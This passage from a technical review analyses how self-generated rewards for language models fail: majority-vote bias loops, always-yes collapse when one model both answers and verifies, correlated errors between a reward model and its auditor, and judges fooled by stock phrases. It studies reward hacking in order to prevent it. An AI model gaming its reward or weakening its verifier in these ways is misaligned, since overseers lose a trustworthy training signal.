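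The mistake also becomes harder to correct. At the start, £100 gets more votes than £96 by chance in about 8 per cent of groups, and those groups train the policy in the right direction. After three rounds that practically never happens, and two thirds of the groups contain no right answer for a checker to compare with the wrong ones. If the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, as He and colleagues prove.

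A wrong majority answer does less damage when the other mistakes are scattered. If the eight answers were two of £96, one of £100 and five different wrong amounts, the majority answer would still be wrong, but only three of the eight rewards would be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an example from TTRL, a majority-vote system. At the start of training, only 37 per cent of its majority answers were correct, but 92 per cent of its rewards were. A self-rewarding policy can therefore learn a good deal from poor labels, at least until training concentrates its mistakes on the same answer.

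### Three measures of reward bias

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, separate three properties of a self-generated reward. The first is its noise, the average distance between the rewards that the policy receives and those that an answer key would give:

$$N = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

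$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $r_i^*$ is the answer key's reward for the same answer. For the coat problem, $N$ is 7/8, or 0.875.

Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

Here $\tilde{r}_i$ is the reward that the policy's own answers alone would produce. When a single policy trains on its own majority vote, $r_i$ and $\tilde{r}_i$ are identical, so $C$ is 1. With an answer key, $C$ would be only 1/8 on the coat problem, because the key agrees with the vote only about £64. But on a question where the majority is right, $C$ would also be 1 with an answer key. High coupling is harmful only where the policy is wrong, so the researchers measure it separately for questions the majority gets right and questions it gets wrong.

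The remaining measure is skew, which shows whether the errors favour wrong answers or penalise right ones:

$$S = \frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}} - \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

Over-reward and under-reward are the average amounts by which rewards exceed or fall short of the answer key's, and $t$ is the share of answers that are right. The second fraction is the ratio that purely random errors would produce. A negative $S$ means the reward is biased towards false acceptance.

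The coat problem alone shows almost no skew. It has five over-rewards and two under-rewards, but three times as many wrong answers as right ones, so $S$ is 0.40 − 0.33, or about +0.07. The skew appears when other questions are included. Suppose the policy also answers an easy question correctly all eight times, and majority voting makes no errors on it. Now 10 of the 16 answers are right, so random errors would mostly be under-rewards. The actual errors are still five over-rewards and two under-rewards, so $S$ falls to about −1.27. Majority voting leans towards false acceptance because it makes no mistakes where the policy is reliably right, and most of its mistakes elsewhere reward a popular wrong answer.

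### Varying noise, skew and coupling separately

Noise, skew and coupling change together in ordinary self-training, so Tan, Yuan and colleagues built an experiment in which they could set each one separately. They generated 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them. Starting from the correct rewards, they flipped some at random to add noise, flipped more in one direction than the other to add skew, and tied the errors to the policy's current predictions to add coupling.

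More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, over-reward reduced accuracy more than under-reward did. Coupling helped on questions where the majority was right and hurt where it was wrong. Errors that followed the policy's own predictions did substantially more damage than the same number of errors unrelated to them. This comparison comes closest to a direct test of the loop, because the two conditions differ in whether the policy's predictions feed back into its reward.

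A second test started from real majority-vote training and used the answer key to repair some of its rewards:

| Rewards repaired | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10 per cent of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 30 per cent of over-rewards | 75.4 |
| 50 per cent of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

Repairing 30 per cent of the over-rewards helped slightly more than repairing every under-reward. The coat problem helps to explain why. Removing the five undeserved rewards leaves all eight answers with 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Restoring the two rewards that the £100 answers deserved instead leaves seven answers with 1. The £96 and £100 answers then all receive the same advantage of +0.38, so the policy still learns to add 20 per cent. A question that teaches nothing does less harm than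 one that teaches an error, provided the policy has other questions to learn from.

The table somewhat exaggerates the difference per error, since over-rewards were probably more numerous and repairing a tenth of them would fix more rewards than repairing a tenth of the under-rewards. The experiment with constant noise doesn't have this problem and also suggests that over-rewards do more damage, as do the earlier studies in which false acceptances were more harmful than false rejections. This is encouraging for the use of auditors, because one that can only cancel undeserved rewards, and never restores deserved ones, would still address the more damaging kind of error.

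Giving partial credit to minority answers, which might look like an easier remedy, appears to help little. Under a frequency reward, each answer's reward is its share of the votes, so £96 gets 0.625, £100 gets 0.25 and £64 gets 0.125. This lowers the noise on the coat problem from 0.875 to 0.59. But GRPO rescales the rewards within the group, which gives each £96 answer an advantage of +0.76, almost the same as under majority voting. In the researchers' arithmetic test, a policy trained with the frequency reward reached 56.9 per cent accuracy, against 57.4 for majority voting.

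The clearest evidence of the loop is that the model stops finding right answers it used to find. Before training, it solved the arithmetic problems in 41.5 per cent of attempts, and for 89.2 per cent of problems it found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts. After majority-vote training, it succeeded in 57.4 per cent of attempts but found the right answer at least once for only 60.2 per cent of problems. These two figures are so close that the model must be giving nearly the same answer to a problem every time, right on somewhat under 60 per cent of problems and wrong on most of the others. Training with an answer key raised both figures, to 93.2 and 95.5 per cent.

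The majority-vote run would have looked successful on average accuracy alone. Gupta and Joshi cite another study with a similar pattern, in which policies lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent new ones, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. RADO's higher benchmark averages could hide the same kind of loss.

### Collapses under majority voting

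Longer training can also lower the average. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on an answer key. At first the two did about equally well on three competition benchmarks, with voting sometimes ahead. Then accuracy under voting declined while the policy's answers agreed with each other more and more. Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions that the share of correct rewards in the majority-vote run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

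He et al. also tested whether better settings would prevent this collapse. They tuned four settings for each of five self-generated rewards, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Combining the most stable choices delayed the collapse to around step 1,000, about four passes through the data. How the runs failed depended on the reward. Runs that used majority voting declined gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, since every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive ones.

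To see how individual answers changed, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model initially preferred, whether right or wrong. In two cases the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and in one it switched from right to wrong. The theory predicts this amplification, but 25 problems and one small model are weak evidence for the exact proportions.

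*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's most extreme case, in which the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the training reward rose. Accuracy collapsed as the number of different final answers in each training batch fell. Eventually the policy gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and even across batches. The vote can't correct a policy in that state, because all its attempts agree and every advantage is zero.

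Ye and colleagues blame a shortcut in which the policy can earn more reward by making common answers more common, without reasoning any better. The shortcut exists because the reward depends on the final answer, and training raises the probability of every token in a rewarded solution, including the answer itself. Their remedy still rewards agreement but leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so only the reasoning changes. They also give the model pairs of its own solutions and have it write a short answer after reading each pair, which adds votes with little extra computation. Over nine benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 43.25 per cent, compared with 41.42 for majority voting and 43.90 for training with an answer key.

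This should prevent a policy from answering "96" to every question, but it does little to protect against a shared mistake in reasoning. In the coat problem, the five solutions that add 20 per cent would still win the vote, and the update would now apply to the reasoning that produced £96. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from this part of the literature that stabilisers without an external signal can delay a collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

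The comparison also makes majority voting look better than it is. When a method collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported its best earlier version, chosen by accuracy on a validation set. That choice requires an answer key. The training reward was still rising when accuracy began to fall, so a developer with no outside evidence would not know when to stop training.

Collapse is not inevitable, however. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent by training on the test questions without their answers. Part of that gain may be recall, since Gupta and Joshi warn that this model has probably seen the problems before. But He and colleagues also found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the majority answer to every problem was wrong. In one test, they trained a model on single problems.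 Its preferred answers to these were mostly wrong, yet it began to answer two other problems correctly. Reinforcing a wrong answer to one problem can apparently make the model favour its preferred answers more strongly on others, which helps where those answers are right.

The loop therefore does most of its damage over long training on many questions. Researchers have tried to interrupt it with a limited number of true labels. For example, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained labels for a few selected questions in *When Self-Belief Misleads*.

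### When one model answers and verifies

Replacing majority voting with a model's judgement adds a second way for the reward to rise undeservedly, because there is now a verifier that could go wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this by using one set of weights as both policy and verifier.

The system converts each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. If an instruction asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has three items, and a response that satisfies two of them scores 2/3. The same model writes the response and then judges whether it satisfies each item.

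Suppose a response breaks a rule against using the word "travel". Its reward can rise from 2/3 to 1 if the policy learns to avoid the word, or if the verifier learns to answer "yes" despite it. With a separate, fixed verifier, training can change only the response. When the policy and verifier share weights, training can also change the verdict, and the reward is the same either way. Dash and colleagues call the end state, in which the verifier approves nearly everything, always-yes collapse.

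They identify another cause: the model, when acting as a verifier, is most likely to overrate the same responses it is most likely to generate as the policy. This could happen even if the verifier judges other models' responses well.

They started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Without any safeguard, the model's score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 training steps.

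In the same paper, the researchers also used the untrained model as a separate, weak verifier. The policy scored 73.83 per cent after 200 steps, about the same as at the start. When the verifier shared weights with the policy, the policy became much worse. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs differ in length, but it suggests that most of the damage came from training the verifier along with the policy rather than from the verifier's initial quality.

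As a remedy, the verifier judges each checklist item up to eight times, which reduces random error. It also trains on examples with known labels and on recent responses to which it gave a clear majority of "yes" or "no" verdicts. A penalty lowers the probability of "yes" on responses that failed the checklist overall but received some "yes" verdicts.

With all of these safeguards in place, the IFEval score rose to 77.02 per cent, about 3 points above the starting model. Using the known labels alone, with a well-chosen penalty and three verdicts per item, gave 75.56 per cent. These gains are small compared with that from a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier, which achieved 84.20 per cent in a longer run. The safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the run that collapsed, so they show that the method can improve a model but not that it stays stable.

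The safeguards also show how hard it is to train a verifier entirely on its own labels. The verifier produced the labels on the recent responses, so a mistake it makes confidently enters its training data as a correct label. Only the examples with known labels can contradict such a mistake, and Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having them.

He et al. are more optimistic about self-verification. In their preliminary test, it kept improving a policy without the collapse they saw under other self-generated rewards. They group it with running a program or checking a formal proof, where the result depends on a computation outside the model. The verifier in *Soft-SVeRL* relied only on its own reading of the response. If that difference explains the results, self-verification is safe to the extent that training cannot change what the check returns.

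### Ensembles without human labels

Tan, Yuan and colleagues also propose a remedy for the problem they diagnose. In their system, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), several policies vote so that no policy sets its own reward. The system uses no human labels.

Suppose a second policy answers the coat problem with six answers of £100, one of £96 and one of £64. The first policy gave two answers of £100, five of £96 and one of £64, so the combined vote is eight for £100 and six for £96, and the right answer wins. The first policy's £96 answers no longer earn a reward, and its coupling on this question falls from 1 to 1/8. If the second policy made the same mistake as the first, pooling their votes would change nothing.

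The system adds two refinements to the pooled vote:

1. It blends the all-or-nothing reward with the frequency reward. The more confident the ensemble is in the majority answer, the more weight the all-or-nothing reward gets.
2. It trains on fewer copies of the majority answer when confidence is low, so a doubtful consensus has less influence.

After training, the researchers merge the policies' weights into a single model, which costs no more to run than any one of them.

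On six maths benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 |
| Policy judges its own answers | 13.4 |
| Majority voting | 33.0 |
| Best earlier method without labels | 35.3 |
| RLER | 37.5 |
| Answer key | 38.9 |

The paper reports that RLER did 6.2 per cent better in relative terms than the best earlier method (2.2 points) and 3.6 per cent worse than training with an answer key (1.4 points). When the policy judged its own answers (second row), training almost halved its accuracy. In the arithmetic experiments, self-judging had lowered the overall coupling but could leave it high on wrong answers, where it matters.

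RLER falls further short of training with an answer key on the arithmetic problems, which the researchers generated themselves to rule out questions the model had already seen. The best version, with four policies, reached 71.5 per cent, which is 11.1 points above the best other method without labels but 21.7 points below training with an answer key. RLER achieved 58 per cent of the improvement possible with an answer key, compared with 89 per cent on the maths benchmarks. The arithmetic result is probably the better guide to how much bias remains, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorised some of the benchmark questions.

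Training with RLER also lost fewer right answers than training with majority voting. After RLER, the model solved 75.8 per cent of arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 60.2 per cent after majority voting. The untrained model solved 89.2 per cent, so even training with the ensemble lost the right answer to many problems.

Most of the benefit comes from pooling. Majority voting within the ensemble, without either refinement, reached 67.6 per cent on arithmetic. But pooling depends on the policies making different mistakes, and RLER's policies all start from the same weights. They diverge because each trains on its own share of the questions. In the main maths experiment, the pooled vote started half a point more accurate than the average policy. This advantage grew to 4.9 points about 40 per cent of the way through training, then shrank to 2.1 by the end.

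When the pooled majority was wrong, the refinements only reduced the noise in the training rewards from 65.5 to 50.5 per cent, so about half of the reward signal on those questions was still wrong. Ensembles weaken the bias loop considerably without human labels, but they cannot detect a mistake that all their members make.

### Applying the results to a separate auditor

In all of these experiments, the policy's rewards come from its own answers, its own verdicts, or close copies of itself. None of them trains a separate reward model under a separate auditor, as RADO does, so applying their results to RADO is an inference.

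RADO prevents the simplest version of the loop by giving the reward model an answer key, which shows that £96 is wrong however common that answer becomes. The loop can still occur through the score for reasoning.

Suppose five of the reward model's eight verdicts approve the reasoning in the "£20 off" solution, two correctly identify the confusion between per cent and pounds, and one rejects the solution for an invented reason. If the auditor labels the five approvals sound and the other three verdicts unsound, RADO can form 15 preference pairs, all of which train the reward model to approve the solution. The policy then receives higher rewards for such solutions, so the reward model has more of them to judge in the next round.

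The same eight verdicts can also produce the opposite result, which is impossible under majority voting. If the auditor labels only the two correct rejections as sound, all 12 possible pairs favour them, even though they are in the minority. With a separate auditor, how much training reinforces a judgement no longer depends on how common it is, provided the auditor doesn't share the reward model's mistake.

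Separate weights should also prevent the fastest form of always-yes collapse, where a single update changes both the answer and the verdict. Collapse could still happen if a lenient auditor gradually makes the reward model lenient.

RADO runs its cycle between the reward model and the auditor only twice, while the majority-vote policies improved for many steps before they declined. Good results after two rounds therefore don't rule out problems after ten. Testing for such problems would require a longer run, scored against evidence that the models did not produce.

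## Whether the auditor's errors are independent of the reward model's

An auditor can help only where the reward model is wrong, so the auditor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time but both are wrong on the same answers, the auditor approves all of the reward model's mistakes.

### How correlation weakens an audit

Suppose the reward model and the auditor each wrongly accept 20 per cent of bad answers, and an answer earns a reward only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of bad answers earn a reward. If their errors overlap, more do. When two models have the same false-acceptance rate $a$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of bad answers that both accept is

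$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1 - a)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this share is 12 per cent. At a correlation of 1, the two models always err together and the share is 20 per cent, the same as with no auditor. The auditor therefore catches 80 per cent of the reward model's false acceptances if their errors are independent, 40 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, and none at a correlation of 1.

A second check also costs some good answers their reward. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good answers, and these errors have the same correlation as the false acceptances. The training signal $J$, which is 1 minus the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, then changes as follows:

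| Checks | Bad answers accepted (%) | Good answers rejected (%) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |
| With auditor, correlation 0 | 4 | 19 | 0.77 |
| With auditor, correlation 0.5 | 12 | 14.5 | 0.735 |
| With auditor, correlation 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |

Even a fully independent auditor raises $J$ by only 0.07, because the extra false rejections offset most of the benefit. If $b$ is each model's false-rejection rate, the change in $J$ is

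$$(1 - \rho)\,[a(1 - a) - b(1 - b)]$$

If the two error rates were reversed, to 10 per cent false acceptances and 20 per cent false rejections, an independent auditor would lower $J$ by 0.07. But $J$ weights both kinds of error equally, and false acceptances do more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. With the original rates, cutting false acceptances from 20 to 4 per cent may therefore help more than the change in $J$ indicates.

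This calculation simplifies RADO, whose auditor labels the reward model's training pairs and has no veto over rewards. Shared mistakes can do more harm in this arrangement. Given one sound and one unsound verdict on the same answer, an auditor that correctly labels 90 per cent of sound verdicts and 80 per cent of unsound ones ranks the two correctly 72 per cent of the time and wrongly 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it gives both the same label and they form no pair.

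Now suppose the auditor shares one of the reward model's biases, so that it approves the unsound verdict 60 per cent of the time and the sound one only 40 per cent. It then ranks the two correctly 16 per cent of the time and reverses them 36 per cent of the time, so more than two thirds of the resulting pairs reinforce the reward model's bias. This is more harmful than a failed veto, which leaves the reward model unchanged.

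### How often language models make the same mistakes

Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey that nine leading models carry only about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a panel of $k$ judges is

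$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar\rho}$$

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. If the judges had made the same number of errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

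Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, on which the annotators also disagreed. But the correlation was higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where the right answers are more definite. On the sentence task, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, so having an auditor explain its judgements does not necessarily make it more independent.

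Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent either. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found similar results among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93 per cent of RewardBench comparisons correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With error rates of about 8 per cent, a second judge would repeat roughly 60 per cent of the first one's errors, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent.

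A weaker judge's errors can be more independent, but that is not enough to make it a good auditor. In the same study, the errors of leading models and small open models had an average correlation of 0.07. The reported averages imply that a small model would repeat about 43 per cent of a leading model's errors, while another leading model would repeat about 50 per cent. However, the small model would also reject about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, compared with 6 per cent for another leading model.

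Using a different type of judge as the auditor may not make its errors much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different kind of automatic judge. The paper suggests possible causes including similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them.

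*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. Judges therefore overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

An average correlation can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. A reward model and an auditor could likewise disagree about most of the difficult solutions but both accept the "£20 off" solution to the coat problem every time, which would be enough to start a bias loop.

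### What RADO's models share

In *RADO*, Tan, Chu and colleagues (2026) started the policy, the reward model and the auditor from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A much larger model, DeepSeek-v3.2, labelled the first training data for both the reward model and the auditor. People corrected about 20 per cent of the labelled samples they reviewed, but any mistakes they missed could have passed to both models.

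Hossain and colleagues provide the closest measured parallel. They used GRPO to train two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. At a correlation of 0.375, the auditor in the earlier calculation would catch half of the reward model's false acceptances instead of 80 per cent.

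RADO's reward model and auditor may be less alike than those two judges, because they learn different tasks and take different inputs, or more alike, because the same teacher labelled the data for both. Tan and colleagues don't report how often both get the same case wrong. A developer could measure this with a modest number of expert labels, since Kohli's estimates of independence settled after about 200 items.

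DeepSeek-v3.2 also helped to evaluate the results. It extracted and analysed the answers for the accuracy scores, and it was one of four judges that rated the quality of the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 7. The others were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and RADO's own auditor for each field. Subtracting the best competing model's rating from RADO's gives RADO's lead according to each judge:

| Judge | Law | Finance | Biomedicine |
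|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| RADO's auditor | +0.16 | +0.17 | +0.25 |

RADO's average lead is 0.19 when its own auditor is the judge, 0.08 when its teacher is, and only 0.02 to 0.04 with the two models that took no part in its training. Shared preferences would produce this pattern. Tan and colleagues suggest that their auditors notice gaps in logic that general models overlook. That could also explain the auditors' ratings, but not the teacher's. The differences are small, and the outside judges may have preferences of their own. GPT-5.1, for example, rated GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, above RADO in law.

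The accuracy scores are less exposed to this problem because the benchmarks have known answers. A test with a weaker teacher offers some further reassurance. Tan and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-v3.2 with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and, at the same time, cut the training set to 1,000 samples:

| Benchmark | Base model | Weaker teacher, less data | Full RADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 73.86 | 79.75 | 81.11 |
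| MMLU, medicine | 75.36 | 78.92 | 80.54 |

The weaker version kept about 81 per cent of the gain in law and 69 per cent in medicine. If DeepSeek-v3.2 still graded the answers, most of the improvement did not depend on the same model being both teacher and grader. The teacher and the amount of data changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects on the gain.

The test also provides little evidence about independence. The new teacher still taught both the reward model and the auditor, and it belongs to the same Qwen family as they do. A better test would give them different teachers or different starting models and count how often both accepted the same bad reasoning.

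### What the auditor cannot see

The auditor's prompt omits the policy's solution, the question, and any accompanying contract or financial table. This can make the two models' errors overlap even if they share no biases. Suppose that in half of the reward model's false acceptances, the rationale gives a plausible but false description of the solution. If the auditor misses all of these and catches 80 per cent of the others, it catches 40 per cent overall, the same as in the first calculation when the correlation was 0.5.

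In an extreme case, the policy may offer no reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases can make language-model judges accept a worthless response, and that Llama-3-70B's false-acceptance rate averaged 80.6 per cent. If RADO's reward model accepted such a response and wrote an ordinary-looking rationale, the auditor could not tell that the solution was empty. An auditor that read the solution might detect this, but the same phrase might also mislead it.

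A financial example in the RADO paper shows both the value and the limits of checking a rationale. A company's obligations rose from $965 million to $1,102 million, and the policy calculated an increase of 14.23 per cent. The reward model rejected this answer because the correct figure was 14.197 per cent. The auditor took the two amounts from the rationale, repeated the calculation and agreed with the reward model.

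But if the reward model had copied the wrong starting amount from the company's accounts, the auditor would have repeated the calculation with that amount. The auditor can check the arithmetic in a rationale, but not whether the reward model took the numbers from the right place.

### Tools as outside evidence

RADO's auditor can search the web and call functions for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, correlation and linear regression. The results come from outside the trained models, so they can expose a mistake that the reward model and the auditor share. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues trained a version of RADO whose auditor had no tools. The table compares this version with the full system and with the best version trained without an auditor. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, and the stock test involves predicting whether a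 share price will rise or fall the next day.

| Test | Base model | Best without an auditor | RADO without tools | RADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 73.86 | 77.33 | 77.20 | 81.11 |
| FinQA | 66.79 | 76.72 | 74.39 | 81.52 |
| MMLU, medicine | 75.36 | 75.21 | 74.81 | 80.54 |
| PubMedQA | 62.40 | 75.81 | 60.81 | 80.39 |
| Stock prediction | 51.34 | 51.46 | 50.31 | 52.58 |

(The paper's other baseline for MMLU, 62.40, is identical to the one for PubMedQA and may be a copying error.)

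Without tools, RADO did worse than its base model on three of the five tests, and worse than the best of seven versions without an auditor on all five. The second comparison is slightly unfair to RADO because the best version was chosen separately for each test, and the gaps on LegalBench and MMLU are less than half a point. Even so, an auditor without tools seems to have added little or nothing, although human experts were presumably still correcting it. Much of RADO's advantage over training without an auditor seems to depend on the tools.

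Tan and colleagues attribute the scores below the base model's to reward hacking, but a fall in accuracy does not measure reward hacking. They would need to compare the rewards during training with the true quality of the same answers, and they report only the final scores. An auditor that made many random errors could also have lowered the scores by spoiling the reward model's training. Reward hacking is also not the most obvious explanation because the reward model is given the correct answer, so a policy that exploited only the reasoning score would still need to get the answer right to earn a reward.

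The size of the 19.58-point gap on PubMedQA is also puzzling. The trained auditor searched the web in only 10.2 per cent of the system's audits, and yes-or-no questions about research probably need little arithmetic. Either a small number of searches corrected very influential labels, or something else differed between the two versions. The 7.13-point gap on FinQA is easier to understand, since the trained auditor used a numerical function on 99.6 per cent of numerical problems.

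Tools can introduce errors too, but this seems to be a small problem, since search caused an error in only 0.8 per cent of 500 manually checked audits. However, the auditor still decides what to search for and how to interpret the results. In the paper's legal example, it had to judge whether giving up the right to certain damages counts as a cap on liability. Its search returned loosely related pages, including some about gym waivers and car-hire insurance, and it concluded that the reward model was right. This matched the answer key, but an auditor that shared the reward model's bias could have read support for a wrong verdict into such results.

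### Weighting votes with an unreliable checker

Even a checker that is often wrong can improve training if its errors differ enough from the policy's. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) added such a checker to majority voting. The policy answers each question 64 times. A second model translates each solution into a short Python program, runs it, and marks the solution as verified if the result matches the answer. Verified solutions get extra votes, and GRPO rewards the solutions that agree with the winning answer.

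Suppose the policy gives five answers of £96 to the coat problem, two of £100 and one of £64. The checker verifies both £100 solutions and mistakenly verifies one of the £96 solutions. If each verified solution counts as five votes, £100 wins by ten votes to nine, whereas ordinary voting would have chosen £96.

The checker in these experiments was unreliable. Only 25.0 to 39.4 per cent of the solutions it verified were correct, depending on the policy, though correct solutions were rare to begin with. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the reported rates imply that about 21 per cent of all solutions were correct, and that the checker verified about 52 per cent of the correct ones and 21 per cent of the wrong ones. Its $J$ was therefore about 0.30, and a verified solution was nearly twice as likely to be correct as an average one.

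Weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three maths benchmarks. The largest gain was 5 percentage points on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent. Many of the other gains were no larger than the variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain 15 wins out of 15.

Counting only the verified solutions was less reliable than giving them extra weight. Suppose six of eight answers to the coat problem are £100, one is £96 and one is £64, and the checker verifies only the £96 solution. If unverified solutions are discarded, £96 wins. If the verified solution counts as five votes, £100 still wins by six votes to five. RADO's audit labels are all-or-nothing, so they resemble the rule that discards unverified solutions. Giving less weight to preference pairs from doubtful audits might make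 RADO less sensitive to a weak auditor's errors, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Much of the benefit came from running the programs. When the same checker judged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions without running any code, the AIME score was 18.3 per cent instead of 20.8. Liao and colleagues also let each of three policies check its own solutions by writing and running code:

| Policy | Majority voting | Checks itself with code | Separate checker with code |
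|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

For two of the three policies, a separate checker was barely better than self-checking, which suggests that the result of running the code mattered more than which model wrote it. The separate checker could solve only 1.7 per cent of the AIME problems, so it was not simply passing on mathematical ability of its own. But a checker can be too weak to help. When the model had only 0.5 billion parameters, its faulty programs made the training labels less stable than those from ordinary voting.

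Running a program ensures that the calculation is correct, but not that the method is. If the checker faithfully translates the policy's mistaken solution to the coat problem into code, the program multiplies 80 by 1.2, gets 96 and verifies the wrong answer.

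## Whether an audit still holds after the policy changes

An auditor whose errors are independent of the reward model's on the current policy's answers may still miss mistakes that the policy learns to make later. RADO runs this risk because Tan and colleagues update the reward model and the auditor in turn while the policy stays fixed, then train the policy against the finished reward model. The auditor therefore learns only from verdicts on the untrained policy's answers.

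For this stage, the untrained policy writes one answer to each of 4,000 questions. After the experts' corrections, the retrained auditor checks the verdicts again, and the reward model retrains on these new labels and the corrected cases from every round so far. This can remove the auditor's old mistakes from the training data, but the answers under review still come from the untrained policy.

Two features of RADO limit how much this matters. The reward model sees the correct answer, so a change in the policy should rarely mislead it about the final result. GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. However, the trained legal model averages 273 tokens of reasoning, whereas the policy's reasoning in the paper's legal example is only 56 words long. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the trained policy's answers differ noticeably from those the auditor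 saw.

GRPO also samples more answers than the audit checks, so a rare mistake is more likely to appear in training than in the audit. Suppose the untrained policy uses a particular bad argument once in 10,000 answers. An audit of 4,000 answers would have about a 33 per cent chance of including it. RADO's GRPO stage draws four answers per question over three passes through the data, so 4,000 questions would produce 48,000 answers, about five of them containing the argument. If the reward model accepts the argument but rejects other answers to the same question, GRPO makes the policy more likely to use it again.

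### What each schedule can detect

The alternative is to update all three models in every round, so that each audit covers the latest policy's answers.

| Schedule | Changes the audit can detect | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trains last (RADO) | New mistakes by the retrained reward model | New kinds of answer that appear during GRPO |
| All three update every round | New mistakes by the reward model, and new kinds of answer from earlier rounds | New kinds of answer within the current round |

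Neither schedule detects a mistake that the reward model and the auditor both make, unless outside evidence exposes it. Updating the policy, the reward model and the auditor takes more expert time, since each new policy needs a new set of hard cases. It also makes the results harder to interpret. If the reward model accepted 60 per cent of answers in one round and 70 per cent in the next, the answers may have changed or the reward model may have become more lenient. A developer can tell which by scoring the new answers with a saved copy of the old reward model. If the old copy accepts only 60 per cent of them, the difference comes from the reward model.

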